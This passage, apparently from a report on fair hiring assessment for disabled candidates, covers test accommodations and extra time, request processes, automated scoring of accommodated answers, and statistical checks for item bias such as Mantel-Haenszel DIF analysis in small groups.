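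These results are consistent with inflated scores for some candidates, but they don't prove it. Sireci and colleagues note that Cahalan's team could not match the courses students took, and that many individuals did better at college than their scores predicted. A student might also get enough time on the SAT but too little support at college, and then the low grades would be the inaccurate measure. An employer that checks scores against supervisors' ratings has the same problem if it never gave the disabled employee suitable equipment.

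### Marking accommodated scores

Testing companies used to mark scores from non-standard sittings, a practice known as *flagging*. Supporters argued that honesty required telling admissions staff when a score might mean something different. But a flag also revealed that the applicant was probably disabled, and it gave staff no indication of how to adjust the score.

The main American testing companies have largely stopped flagging scores from tests taken with accommodations. ETS agreed to stop flagging several tests in 2001, after a man with no hands sued over his flagged score on a business school admission test. The College Board ended flags for extra time on the SAT in 2003, and the body that runs the LSAT agreed to end them in a 2014 settlement.

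The prediction studies do not justify a return to flagging. Scores over-predict on average for students with learning disabilities, but that is no reason to discount the score of a blind applicant, or of any particular applicant with dyslexia. An employer should keep a confidential record of the testing conditions for whoever studies the test's accuracy, but should not show it to the hiring manager.

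Unlike an accommodation, a modification changes what the test measures. The score report should name what was measured, such as "understanding of a passage heard aloud", and avoid putting the result on the ordinary scale. In *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* (2016), Dorans and Cook describe an extreme case of mixing scores. During the First World War, the US Army gave recruits who couldn't read English a separate test of pictures and designs. It measured something different from the written test, but in 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham put scores from both on a single scale and concluded that some racial and ethnic groups were inherently less intelligent.

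### The critics' case

Benjamin Lovett and Lawrence Lewandowski are among the best-known critics of how schools and colleges grant extra time. They argue that little evidence supports the usual amounts of time or the usual ways of deciding who gets it. They don't oppose accommodations as such, and Lovett teaches that some students need them for a fair assessment.

In a 2013 experiment, Lewandowski, Cohen and Lovett gave a 15-minute reading test to 26 students with learning disabilities and 50 without, then allowed 50% and finally 100% more time. The students without disabilities gained slightly more from the extra time. About 25% more time would have let the students with disabilities attempt as many questions as the others did in standard time, but 50% is the more common allowance in the United States. When the time limit is this tight, 50% more time would help most students, so those who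 receive it have an advantage over those who don't.

The evidence for ADHD is weaker still. In a study by Miller, Lewandowski and Antshel, 38 college students with ADHD and 38 without gained equally from extra time. Lovett and Leja found that students with more ADHD symptoms benefited less, possibly because someone who can't concentrate for an hour won't necessarily use 90 minutes well. Yet more than 80% of students with ADHD receive extra time, according to a 2021 review described by Education Week (2025).

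The school a student attends substantially affects whether they get extra time, even after allowing for differences between students, according to a research summary from Teachers College, Columbia University. Helwig and Tindal found, in a study of about 1,200 students, that teachers are poor at predicting who will benefit. A student whose family can find a cooperative school or pay for an assessment may therefore get extra time when an equally impaired student doesn't.

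Lynn Fuchs and colleagues tried a more objective method with 192 pupils with learning disabilities and 181 without. All of them took short maths tests with and without each accommodation. A disabled pupil qualified for an accommodation only if their gain was roughly one standard deviation above the average gain for pupils without disabilities. Teachers had recommended accommodations for many more pupils than qualified. The method gives evidence about each individual, but short tests are noisy, and few employers could ask applicants to take everything twice.

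Lovett also teaches a five-question model from S. E. Phillips, a specialist in testing law. The questions are whether a change alters the skill being tested, whether it alters the meaning of the score, whether people without disabilities would benefit too, whether the disabled person could adapt to standard conditions, and whether the evidence of disability is unreliable. A "yes" to any of them counts against the accommodation. The first two are sound, but the third penalises disabled people for a badly chosen time limit, and the fourth is hard to reconcile with *Enyart*, where the candidate's having managed with other arrangements before was not enough to justify refusing the accommodation.

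### Replies, and more time for everyone

One reply is that withdrawing extra time because the average gain is small would harm the pupils who gain a lot. In Elliott and Marquart's study, its effect on individual pupils with disabilities ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Digital Promise's *Making Extended Time Work for All Students* (2025) describes a similar split, in which pupils who work methodically but slowly benefit most, while others disengage however long they have. The critics could fairly answer that this supports deciding case by case rather than giving a standard 50% allowance.

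Digital Promise, an American education organisation, also argues from its own NAEP study that extra time helps students with learning disabilities "without inflating their abilities". A study of disabled students alone can't establish this, because researchers would also have to give extra time to students without disabilities and see whether they gained.

A better reply accepts the critics' evidence but proposes a different remedy. If everyone does better with more time, and speed isn't part of the skill, the time limit is the problem. Sireci and colleagues suggest that longer limits for all would reduce the need for individual extensions. Cuff and colleagues add that giving someone too much extra time does little harm when other candidates already have enough, because more time wouldn't help them. Uneven diagnosis would also matter less if everyone had enough time.

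Longer sittings in exam halls cost more in rooms and invigilators, but most automated tests run on the candidate's own computer, so extra minutes cost the employer very little. An employer can check its existing records for signs of time pressure. Researchers at Ofqual estimated time pressure in GCSE papers, the exams English pupils take at about 16, from questions left unanswered at the end. The equivalent in a recorded interview is the share of answers cut off by the time limit. If more than a few candidates run out of time, the employer should lengthen the limit and check again.

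Some people will still need an individual extension. A candidate who types with an eye-tracking device might need several times as long as even the most generous general limit allows. If the job requires speed, the employer should test it in a separate exercise, at the pace of the actual work, so that a time limit doesn't affect every other score.

### When software marks the accommodated answer

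Most of this research concerns conventional tests. Automated scoring adds another risk, because an accommodation may let a person show the skill in a form that the software has rarely or never processed. The software may then score the response incorrectly, even though the candidate received the accommodation they requested.

A deaf candidate may answer in sign language while an interpreter speaks. The software then scores the interpreter's choice of words and, if it measures pauses, how far the interpreter lags behind. A dictated essay may have perfect spelling but odd punctuation, or a wrong word that sounds like the right one. Someone using a communication device may have a synthetic voice that is easy to transcribe, but give short answers because each sentence takes so long to compose. A scorer that has learned to associate length with quality will mark those answers down.

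The closest direct evidence is the ETS study described earlier, in which software tended to give people with speech or hearing impairments higher scores than human raters did. The candidates spoke for themselves rather than through an interpreter or a device, so the study cannot settle these cases. But a skilled interpreter could also raise a score by making an ordinary answer sound polished.

In *Scoring*, Laitusis treats automated scoring as a new fairness issue for disabled people and proposes a professional standard for process data (records of clicks, keystrokes and timing), because accommodations and assistive technology change these data. A blind candidate using a screen reader moves through a page differently from someone using a mouse, so software that uses timing to estimate ability could misjudge that candidate even if every answer were correct.

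An employer or vendor can test for these errors by having people and software mark the same answers. Suppose the human markers' results match the first invented test, with disabled candidates' scores rising from 60 to 72 with the accommodation, but the software's scores rise only from 60 to 64. The accommodation worked, but the software missed 8 of the 12 points of improvement. Anyone who saw only the software's scores would wrongly conclude that the accommodation hardly helped.

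The test needs these steps:

1. Collect real answers given with the accommodation, and ordinary answers to the same questions.
2. Have at least two trained people mark each answer without seeing the software's score. Someone fluent in the sign language should mark the signed original, because a marker who hears only the interpreter will repeat any mistakes in the interpretation.
3. Subtract the human score from the software's score for every answer, and compare the average difference for accommodated answers with that for ordinary ones.
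4. Count the large individual errors as well, since an average of zero can conceal some scores that are much too high and others that are much too low.

The vendor should report these differences as well as the correlation. If the software took exactly 8 points off every accommodated answer, its correlation with the human scores for those answers would not change.

A second experiment can show what causes a difference in scores. The vendor produces each answer in a set in two forms, such as typed and dictated, or spoken by a person and by a communication device. Since the content is the same, any difference in score comes from the form. For sign language, two interpreters can voice the same recording, and the gap between the two scores shows how much scoring depends on the interpreter. Staged answers are easier to collect than real ones, but they leave out things like fatigue and hurried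 editing, so they can't replace the comparison with human markers.

Before looking at the results, the vendor should decide how large an error it will accept. A reasonable limit is the amount by which two trained human markers usually disagree. Until the software's error is within that limit for a given form of answer, a person should mark those answers, using the same criteria as for everyone else.

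## Letting people ask for a different assessment

An employer may have captions, typed formats and trained human markers ready but give a deaf candidate the standard test because she never learned she could ask for a different one. Other candidates know they can ask but don't, because they expect the request to count against them.

### What applicants say happens now

For *Screened Out* (2024), Luria, Scherer and colleagues asked 17 disabled people to try up to eight simulated hiring tests, including personality questionnaires, timed games and a recorded video interview. Eleven had or wanted hourly-paid work, and six were lawyers or law students. The participants took the tests on two practice websites for job seekers, and each then spoke to a researcher for an hour. The team presented the work as *Disqualified by Disability* at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction.

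Participants who looked for information about accommodations found none. One website had a setting for 25% more time, and the other offered nothing. Nine people could not complete at least one test because of their disability, and seven more scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. An employer with a legal duty to accommodate might offer more than a practice website, so the study is better evidence about the tests than about how employers respond to requests.

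For *Surveilling Suitability* (2026), Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues held focus groups and interviews with 19 disabled people about AI-scored video interviews. Nine had taken one, and none of the nine had succeeded. One participant, who has periods of "brain fog", relied on asking interviewers to clarify their questions, which a recording doesn't allow. Another, who has dyslexia, had done better in an interview where the employer sent the questions ahead and allowed breaks.

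The researchers told participants that systems like HireVue's analyse facial expressions, but HireVue stopped scoring these in 2020. The participants' objections to facial scoring therefore have little bearing on HireVue's current product, but their complaint about having nobody to ask applies to any recorded interview.

For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues interviewed 17 job seekers between June and September 2024, mostly about software that screens applications. One said that an algorithm filters people out "before you could even get to a human". Participants couldn't see the employers' software, so they could only guess why it rejected them, but they knew from experience that they hadn't reached a person who could consider their circumstances.

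Small studies like these can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is. Nine of 17 is 53%, but even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 77%. These samples were not random, and none of the studies included non-disabled people for comparison. In Luria's study, 16 of the 17 participants either couldn't complete an arithmetic game or scored below the fifth percentile on it. Their disabilities probably explain much of that, but the game may also be hard for anyone new to it.

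A single case can be enough for a vendor to justify a repair. If a test stops one person's screen reader from working, it will probably do the same for other people who use that software.

*Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026), a larger survey for the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), questioned 362 recent job seekers, 251 of them disabled. About 42% had been through an automated interview or test, with no difference by disability. When asked about one such test, 10% of disabled people and 5% of others said they had run out of time, and 15% of disabled people and 5% of others reported other trouble. Each 5% figure represents only three people, so the true gaps could be much larger or smaller.

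Most disabled respondents reported neither problem, so the survey results are more positive than the interviews. But 72% of survey participants had a university degree, and the researchers did not ask directly whether people had received accommodations.

One blind respondent took a spoken-English test that came with a stern warning against having other applications open, so the respondent closed the screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. A phone call to someone who could permit the screen reader would have solved the problem.

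### How a request should work

An employer can prevent many of these failures with a process like this:

1. Tell every candidate what each task measures, how the employer scores it and what it demands, such as speaking to a camera or working against a clock. Luria recommends making the use of such tests clear in the job advertisement, according to GovTech's *Digitized Discrimination*. A participant in her study wanted employers to say whether they were looking for speed or depth. A practice task would also let a blind candidate find out quickly whether the test works with a screen reader.

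2. Let candidates ask before the test starts. The invitation should include a phone number and an email address as well as a link, because someone who can't use the website can't use a form on it either. The form should ask which part of the test will cause difficulty and what would help, and leave out any question about diagnosis. Some problems appear only during the test, so candidates also need a way to stop the clock and ask then.

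3. Give a named person the authority to grant requests. Luria and colleagues want a human "empowered to promptly act" before the assessment, and Imteyaz and colleagues add that applicants must be able to reach a person easily. Whoever grants the request should try the arrangement on the actual platform. In D.K.'s case, that would have revealed whether the promised subtitles existed.

4. Set a deadline for answering, and suspend the candidate's own deadline until then. American law sets no fixed number of days. Two working days seems reasonable for captions or extra time, though booking an interpreter may take longer. The employer should also keep a place open, since an accommodation is useless once someone else has the job.

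5. Keep the request away from the people and software that score candidates or choose between them. AFB's *Application, Assessment, and Interviewing* notes that when employers invite applicants to disclose a disability for affirmative action, they must store the answers apart from the application. They should treat accommodation requests the same way. Complete separation is sometimes impossible, because anyone who marks an interpreted answer will hear the interpreter. That marker should then have no part in the hiring decision.

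### Why people hesitate to ask

A candidate who asks for a change usually reveals something about their health to the organisation that is about to judge them. They can reasonably fear that this will hurt their chances, given how language models and human employers treat openly disabled applicants. In an earlier AFB study that Shock and Silverman cite, some people waited until they had the job to ask for accommodations because they "feared denial or a negative reaction".

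Many people eventually disclose their disability. AFB reports that 81% of the blind and low-vision participants in its workplace study had told their current or most recent employer. The figure was 85% for White participants and 75% for others. These figures leave out people who disclosed and never got a job, because everyone counted had found an employer.

Not disclosing a disability also has drawbacks. Most of Luria's participants thought the tests would expose their disability anyway, through a poor result or a request for help. One said the alternative to disclosing was to "bomb that part of the test". Another put more effort into hiding the disability than into the tasks, so the score partly reflected that strain.

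Some people prefer to disclose a disability early. A participant with a vision disability wanted to find out at once whether an employer would object, and a few of Kameswaran's participants had mentioned their disability in ordinary interviews to see how the interviewer reacted. Candidates can't see a reaction in a recorded interview, so they risk disclosing without learning anything about the employer.

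Keeping requests separate from hiring decisions won't encourage people to ask unless they know about the separation and believe it is real. The notice to candidates should therefore say who will see a request, what they will record and when they will delete that record.

### Proof, trust or open choice

An employer can limit changes to an assessment to people who prove they need them, grant changes to anyone who asks, or let all candidates choose from several formats.

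| Design | What the candidate reveals | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request, with proof | A need and medical evidence | Deters people who only want an advantage | Adds delay and cost, and excludes people without a diagnosis |
| On request, without proof | A need | Quick and simple | Some people may ask without needing the change |
| Choice of formats for everyone | Only the format they prefer | Nobody has to explain themselves | Scores from different formats may not be comparable |

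Asking for proof of need is most useful when a change would also help people who don't need it. A sighted candidate has no reason to ask for a test that works with a screen reader, so requiring evidence only delays blind candidates. Extra time on a rushed test, however, helps almost everyone, so an employer that won't give it to all candidates has a better case for asking for evidence, within the legal limits described earlier.

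Even then, medical evidence is an unreliable filter, because some people can get a diagnosis much more easily than others. Someone whose test invitation expires in five days may also be unable to get an appointment in time.

One of Luria's participants suggested a drop-down menu that would offer, for instance, audio instructions to people with dyslexia and more time to people with anxiety. Labeling the options by format alone would be safer, so that choosing "audio instructions" doesn't disclose a condition. The hiring manager doesn't need to see the choice.

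If anyone can choose a format, the employer has to find out whether the formats produce equivalent scores. If people who type their answers score higher than people who speak, the cause may be the format or the kind of person who chooses it. The vendor can separate these two effects by asking volunteers to answer similar questions in both formats, with the order assigned at random.

Most employers would probably do best to let people choose freely from a list of common formats, accept requests for other changes, and require proof only for changes that would give almost anyone an advantage. Requests are still necessary because some needs, such as a particular kind of interpreter, are too individual to list.

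### Are too many people asking?

Worries about abuse come mainly from education, where requests have grown quickly. In *The Law School Accommodations Racket* (2026), Andrew Testerman, a graduate of UC Berkeley's law school, says that 37.5% of the school's students receive disability accommodations, compared with around 7% of people taking the California bar exam. He adds that 98% of the school's disabled students have ADHD, anxiety or depression as a primary or secondary diagnosis.

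Berkeley's campus-wide disability programme served 4,153 students in 2020–21 and 5,711 in 2024–25, according to Tanos (2026), in *Critics Slam UC Berkeley School of Law*. Requests for supervised exams rose faster, from 3,822 in 2021–22 to 14,103 in 2024–25. Tanos also cites figures from *The Atlantic* showing that 38% of Stanford students have registered with the university's accessibility office but only 24% receive academic or housing help, so registrations overstate how many people get an accommodation.

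Testerman infers that many students are abusing the system. Some specialists instead told *The Atlantic* that more people now get mental health care and fewer are ashamed to seek it. We can't tell from the totals how many of the students need help. Even the low figure for the bar exam is ambiguous, since law schools may be too generous, or bar examiners may be too strict, as they were with Stephanie Enyart.

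Testerman's description of his first law exam is more persuasive than his totals. He barely finished in three hours, and several students he spoke to did not finish, while those with accommodations had four and a half to six hours. His complaint is a good argument for an exam with more time or less material.

In July 2025, Ofqual withdrew ten years of statistics on exam accommodations in England, where they are called "access arrangements", after finding that the figures exaggerated the number of pupils with extra time. The data had included duplicate applications and pupils who sat no exams that year, according to *Understanding and improving access arrangements* (Ofqual, 2025). Ofqual said the errors did not mean that schools or exam boards had granted arrangements wrongly.

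The revised figures are still high. Ofqual's *Access arrangements for GCSE, AS and A level* estimates that between 16.6% and 25.5% of pupils assessed in 2024–25 had permission for 25% extra time. Ofqual expected the upper figure to fall as more data arrived. It has asked exam boards to review the system and improve their monitoring.

The gap between private and state schools has since widened, according to *The growing gap between private and state students on exam time* (Tes, 2026). Private schools may be requesting too much extra time, state schools may be missing pupils who need it, or both. *Universities need to get a grip on reasonable adjustments* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that better attitudes towards disabled students at British universities have not yet produced reliable support.

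These trends may not carry over to hiring, because a job applicant has to ask each new employer and risk a bad reaction every time, while a student can use one approval for years of exams. An employer can check whether they do by counting how many people actually take its test with each change, which also avoids the error in Ofqual's old figures.

### Software that guesses who is disabled

An employer might use software to infer who is disabled and offer them help, so that candidates don't have to decide whether to ask for a different assessment. Kameswaran and colleagues write that HireVue and similar platforms already detect disability automatically, but concede that it is unclear how. There is reason to be cautious about this claim, because HireVue says it scores only words.

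Their participants disliked the idea even when it was meant to help. They wanted to decide for themselves when to disclose and to whom, and they doubted that software could recognise conditions that vary so much from person to person. The software might also label non-disabled people as disabled.

A guess creates a health record about someone who may have chosen to say nothing, and the record remains even if they decline the help. The vendor could reuse it to train other software, or the employer could see it. Someone with a rare condition may be identifiable even after the vendor removes their name.

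Inferring a candidate's disability may also break the American ban on medical inquiries before a job offer. Candidates who ask for captions volunteer the information, but the software obtains it without asking them. Intending to help may not be a defence, because the ban covers the inquiry itself. Kameswaran and colleagues say there is no specific guidance on automated detection under the ADA and want future guidance to prohibit it.

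Looking for faults in the test is safer. If many people abandon a form at the same step or submit it repeatedly, Imteyaz and colleagues suggest treating that as a sign of an accessibility problem. The employer can count these events without identifying anyone. Every question can also have a button that lets any candidate pause and choose another way to answer.

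## Checking a test for bias when the disabled group is small

Disabled candidates may finish a question but get it wrong too often, and counting abandoned forms won't reveal this. Test developers find such questions by comparing how whole groups answer. The standard method works well for large groups, such as men and women, but can easily miss a serious problem in a small one.

### Comparing people of equal ability

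Suppose 80% of non-disabled candidates answer a question correctly but only 60% of disabled candidates do. The question may be unfair, or the disabled candidates in this sample may know less about the subject. To separate these explanations, developers compare candidates of similar ability, usually measured by total test score. If candidates of similar ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly, the question (or "item", in testing terms) shows *differential item functioning* (DIF).

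The best-known check is the Mantel-Haenszel method. The analyst sorts candidates into bands by total score, counts the right and wrong answers in each band, and combines the bands into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = sum of (others right × disabled wrong ÷ everyone in the band) / sum of (others wrong × disabled right ÷ everyone in the band)

A ratio of 1 means that matched people do equally well, and a higher ratio means that the question is harder for disabled people. ETS converts the ratio to its own scale using the natural logarithm (ln):

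ETS value = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio)

Zero means no difference, and negative values mean the question is harder for the disabled group. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) gives the rule ETS uses to sort questions into three categories. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates the cut-offs into probabilities.

| Category | ETS rule | Chance of a right answer at the cut-off, if matched others have 50% |
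|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Not significantly different from zero, or smaller than 1 in size | |
| B, moderate | Everything else | About 39% (value of −1) |
| C, large | At least 1.5 in size, and significantly greater than 1 | About 35% (value of −1.5) |

Interview answers are usually marked on a scale rather than as right or wrong. *Test Fairness*, Smarter Balanced's technical report on school tests shared by several American states, compares the average marks of matched pupils on questions worth more than one point. It counts a statistically significant gap as large if the gap exceeds a quarter of a standard deviation.

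DIF does not prove bias. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally able men do. The question is fair in a licensing test for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but might be unfair in a test of general knowledge. Somebody still has to read each flagged question and compare it with the skill the test is meant to measure.

### One question and 120 people

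Here is an invented result for one question and one band of equally able candidates:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Disabled | 12 | 8 | 60% |

The odds ratio is (80 × 8) ÷ (20 × 12) = 2.67, so the ETS value is −2.35 × ln(2.67), or about −2.3. That is well past the cut-off for a large difference.

The rule also requires statistical significance. The standard error of the logarithm is √(1/80 + 1/20 + 1/12 + 1/8) = 0.52, which is 1.22 on the ETS scale. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −4.7 to +0.1. Because this interval just includes zero, ETS would classify the question as A (negligible).

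With the same percentages but more people, the category changes:

| Disabled | Non-disabled | ETS value | 95% interval | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | −2.3 | −4.7 to +0.1 | A |
| 40 | 200 | −2.3 | −4.0 to −0.6 | B |
| 100 | 500 | −2.3 | −3.4 to −1.2 | C |

The question is equally hard for disabled people in every row. If the true difference were exactly this large, an analyst with 20 disabled and 100 non-disabled people would classify the difference as negligible about half the time. Adding non-disabled people hardly helps, because even with an unlimited number of them, the interval for 20 disabled people would run from about −4.4 to −0.2.

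Finding no bias in a small group is therefore weak evidence that a question is fair. A vendor that reports "no significant DIF for disabled candidates" should also give the number of disabled candidates and the interval for each question. A single employer may have fewer than twenty disabled candidates. In *Brookes*, for example, only a few applicants had declared autism.

*A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even with larger samples. Smarter Balanced's table of categories for one-point questions uses only the size of the DIF, so the invented question would count as C if the group met Smarter Balanced's minimum sample size. That approach catches more bad questions but also flags more harmless ones. For an employer, a false alarm usually means that someone rereads a question.

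### What else can hide a problem

Matching people by total score can go wrong if several questions are unfair to disabled people. Their total scores are then too low, so the analyst compares them with people who have less of the skill being tested.

Wallin and Huang (2026) show the consequences with a five-question test in *Differential Item Functioning*, adapted here to disability. The first three questions are fair. On the other two, a disabled person who ought to have a 50% chance of answering correctly has only a 35% chance on the fourth and a 31% chance on the fifth. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the fifth question is fair will conclude that disabled people are less able and that the first three questions favour them. This conclusion fits the answers exactly as well as the true explanation does, so no amount of data of the same kind can show which is right.

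If all five questions were harder for disabled people by the same amount, none would stand out. The analyst would find no DIF, and the disadvantage would look like lower ability. This is a serious risk in an automated interview, where the same software transcribes every answer. If the software garbles a candidate's speech throughout, the total score is as wrong as the score for each question.

ETS reduces the problem by removing suspicious questions from the total score and matching people again. Zwick found that this helps when most of the DIF favors one group but can hurt when the DIF is balanced between groups. The method works only if the remaining questions are fair. Newer methods don't need a list of fair questions in advance, but Wallin and Huang stress that these methods need some other assumption, often that only a minority of questions are unfair.

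A better solution is to match people on something the suspected fault doesn't affect. In *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied spoken answers in an English test and matched pupils on their reading, writing and listening. An employer could match candidates with impaired speech to other candidates by their scores on a written exercise in the same skill, as long as typing isn't also a barrier for them.

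*Pooling people with different disabilities* can hide a very large effect. For example, a question may have a diagram that a screen reader can't describe. Suppose 10 of the 100 disabled candidates in a band are blind, and only 2 of those 10 answer correctly. The other 90 do as well as non-disabled people, at 80%. Overall, 74% of disabled candidates answer correctly, which gives an ETS value of about −0.8, and that is category A regardless of how many people take the test. For blind candidates alone, the value is about −6.5.

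Separating pupils by disability produces very small groups. Even in Smarter Balanced, a huge programme, the braille test results cover only 5 to 21 pupils per grade and subject.

*Undisclosed disability* puts disabled people in the comparison group. Suppose 150 of 1,000 equally able candidates are disabled and have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, compared with 80% for the rest. If only 50 of the disabled candidates disclose, the expected ETS value shrinks from −2.3 to −2.0, which is a fairly small distortion. The bigger problem is that the margin of error grows from about 0.9 to 1.4, because the group identified as disabled is two-thirds smaller. The people who disclose may also differ from those who don't, for example by having more visible disabilities.

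### Getting more from small numbers

*Combining several years of results* is the simplest remedy. Zwick recommends better rules for doing this so that developers can analyse smaller groups. The results must all come from the same question and be scored by the same version of the software. A vendor that has updated its software can rescore old recordings with the current version, if it has kept them lawfully.

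*Bayesian shrinkage* combines the result for one question with what the analyst knows about the others. Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (1997), in *An Investigation of the Validity of an Empirical Bayes Approach to Mantel-Haenszel*, examined a version that assumes the true DIF values of a test's questions follow a bell curve. If the curve is centred on zero, the adjusted value is:

adjusted value = observed value × spread² ÷ (spread² + standard error²)

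Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1. The question with 20 disabled candidates had a standard error of 1.22, so its value of −2.3 shrinks to about −0.9. On these assumptions, there is a 46% chance that the question is at least moderately harder for disabled people and a 23% chance that it is much harder, so "negligible" would be a poor summary of the result.

In trials of this approach, estimates from groups averaging 117 and 40 people were about as stable as ordinary estimates from two groups of 240. An employer can also use the probabilities to weigh the two possible mistakes. If keeping an unfair question is five times as bad as reviewing a fair one, the employer should review any question with more than a one-in-six chance of being unfair. *Using Loss Functions for DIF Detection* reports that weighing mistakes this way worked better than using the A, B and C categories,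 especially in small samples.

Shrinkage can also do harm, because it treats an extreme result as probably due to chance. If a question blocks every screen reader, its bias really is extreme, but shrinkage would pull the estimate of that bias towards those for ordinary questions. The estimate also depends on how much bias is assumed to vary between questions, so the analyst should try several assumptions.

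*Tree methods* search for affected groups instead of requiring an analyst to choose them in advance. The software splits candidates by recorded characteristics, such as age or first language, wherever a split reveals a difference in how a question works. It might find that a question is unfair only to older people with a hearing impairment, a group the analyst might not have thought to check. But it can use only the characteristics on record, and testing many splits makes chance findings more likely. In one simulated comparison in *Item focussed Trees for the Identification of Items in Differential Item Functioning* (2015), the trees did better than the other methods but found only 61% of the faulty questions.

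Some models sort test takers into hidden groups using only their answers, so nobody has to disclose a disability. Wallin and Huang caution that the analyst then needs other information to work out what the groups mean. A cluster of people with unusual answers might be disabled, bored or taught from a different textbook.

Recruiting disabled people to try the test is probably the best use of an employer's or vendor's money. The tester can choose people with the disabilities most likely to cause trouble, watch them work and ask what went wrong. If a fault affects 30% of people with a certain disability, there is a 97% chance that it will affect at least one of ten participants. If none of the ten has any trouble, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. A trial this small can find common faults but can't show that a test is fair.

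The volunteers may be more confident than applicants, and their results don't decide whether they get a job. But they have agreed to discuss their disability, and because they aren't applying for a job, the American ban on asking applicants about health is much less of an obstacle. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness for People with Disabilities?* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021) describes several ways to collect disability data for testing a system under British data protection law. An employer shouldn't rely on its own applicants' consent, because they may not feel free to refuse.

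### What published analyses have found

Smarter Balanced publishes DIF results for pupils with an Individualized Education Program (IEP), the plan that American schools write for pupils who need special education. These are the totals for the questions in use in 2023–24, across grades 3 to 8 and 11:

| | English | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Questions analysed | 6,173 | 4,812 |
| Moderately harder for IEP pupils | 324 | 398 |
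| Much harder for IEP pupils | 47 | 34 |
| Moderately easier for IEP pupils | 72 | 113 |
| Much easier for IEP pupils | 3 | 13 |
| Not analysed because too few pupils answered | 3,741 | 5,598 |

About 6% of the English questions and 9% of the maths questions were at least moderately harder for IEP pupils than for others with the same overall score. Chance probably produced some of these differences. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when a method flags only about 5% of questions, many of the flags may be false. But chance alone should produce roughly equal numbers of flags in each direction, and in English there were five times as many against IEP pupils as in their favour.

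The low totals offer little reassurance. The IEP group combines all disabilities, so a question that blocks only blind pupils could go undetected. The comparison group includes disabled pupils who get accommodations under a different kind of plan. More than half of the maths questions had no result.

In *Examining Differential Item Functioning in Reading Assessments for Students with Disabilities* (2008), Abedi and colleagues looked at where in a reading test DIF occurs. They matched ninth graders on the first half of each section. Disabled pupils did worse than their matched peers on the second half, which suggests tiredness or lack of time more than badly written questions. The pattern did not appear in grade 3. They did not know which disabilities or accommodations the pupils had, so they could not test these explanations.

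Accommodations can also cause DIF. In *Assessing Students With Disabilities in Kentucky*, Koretz and Hamilton (1999) describe an earlier study of the state's tests that found DIF in maths. The study also found apparently excessive accommodations and implausibly high average scores for some groups of disabled pupils. An analyst who mixes accommodated and ordinary sittings can't tell whether DIF comes from an unfair question or from a helper who gave too much help.

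### Comparing the software's marks with human marks

Vendors of automated scoring software usually compare its marks with human marks for each group. They convert both sets of marks to standard deviation units and average the difference. An average difference of more than 0.1 calls for investigation, according to Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*.

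This measure can flag a fair scorer as biased. Loukina and colleagues took spoken answers from an English test by speakers of six languages and made an artificial scorer by adding random errors to the human marks. The scorer used no information about the speakers' languages, yet it scored German speakers 0.13 too low and Japanese speakers 0.11 too high. An imperfect scorer tends to pull marks towards the middle, and the German speakers had mostly high marks and the Japanese speakers mostly low ones. When the researchers compared samples with the same spread of human marks, the gaps almost disappeared.

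An unfair scorer can also pass another measure, the share of variation in its errors explained by the speaker's language. The researchers built a second scorer that ignored the answers and used only the person's native country and the country where they took the test. Language explained 0.2% of the variation in this scorer's errors, compared with 5.8% for the scorer that copied human marks. But after the researchers controlled for each answer's human mark, language explained a further 20.7% of the variation for the country-based scorer and no significant amount for the other.

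Scoring software tends to pull marks towards the average, so a vendor should compare disabled and non-disabled people who received the same human mark. This tendency might also explain part of the earlier ETS finding that software gave people with speech impairments higher marks than humans did, if those people had below-average human marks.

All these comparisons treat the human marks as correct. Loukina and colleagues say they ignored possible human bias to keep the analysis simple. Kwako and colleagues studied pupils in grades 9 to 12 and found that, among those with similar reading, writing and listening skills, human marks for speaking differed between Spanish speakers and other first-language groups by an average of 0.196 standard deviations. A scorer built on the language model BERT increased this difference by only 0.025. A vendor that compared BERT's marks with the human marks would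 see the small increase but could miss the much larger difference already in the human marks.

That difference isn't necessarily prejudice, since people who read equally well may not speak equally well. The study also excluded disabled pupils, so it can't show how markers respond to impaired speech. In his dissertation, *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment*, Kwako reports that the transcription software was biased too, but that this did not bias the speaking scores. He also reduced bias in both human and automated scores, though the methods had limitations, especially when the cause of the bias was unknown.

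A vendor can check for human bias against impaired speech by giving some markers the recording and others a careful transcript of the same answer. If the listeners give lower marks than the readers, but only for speakers with dysarthria, the voice is probably affecting the listeners' judgement. For a job that doesn't require clear speech, the readers' marks are the better standard for testing the software.

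### Why equal pass rates don't protect an individual

Auditors often compare *selection rates*, the share of each group that an employer advances. *Statistical parity* means these rates are equal. Suppose an employer advances 30% of 900 non-disabled applicants and 30% of 100 disabled ones. This meets statistical parity, but the disabled group might include ten deaf applicants who all failed because the questions had no captions. Adding a single disability category to an audit like New York City's would not reveal this.

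Unequal rates don't prove that a test is unfair either. Loukina and colleagues don't expect different groups to have the same spread of scores, because education and resources are unequally distributed. The employer has to find out whether the gap comes from the test or from differences in the skill it measures.

Enforcing parity can also help the wrong people. An employer could equalise the rates by adding five points to every disabled applicant's score. A wheelchair user who had no difficulty with the interview would gain the same five points as a deaf applicant who had to guess the questions and whose score was almost useless as a measure of their ability.

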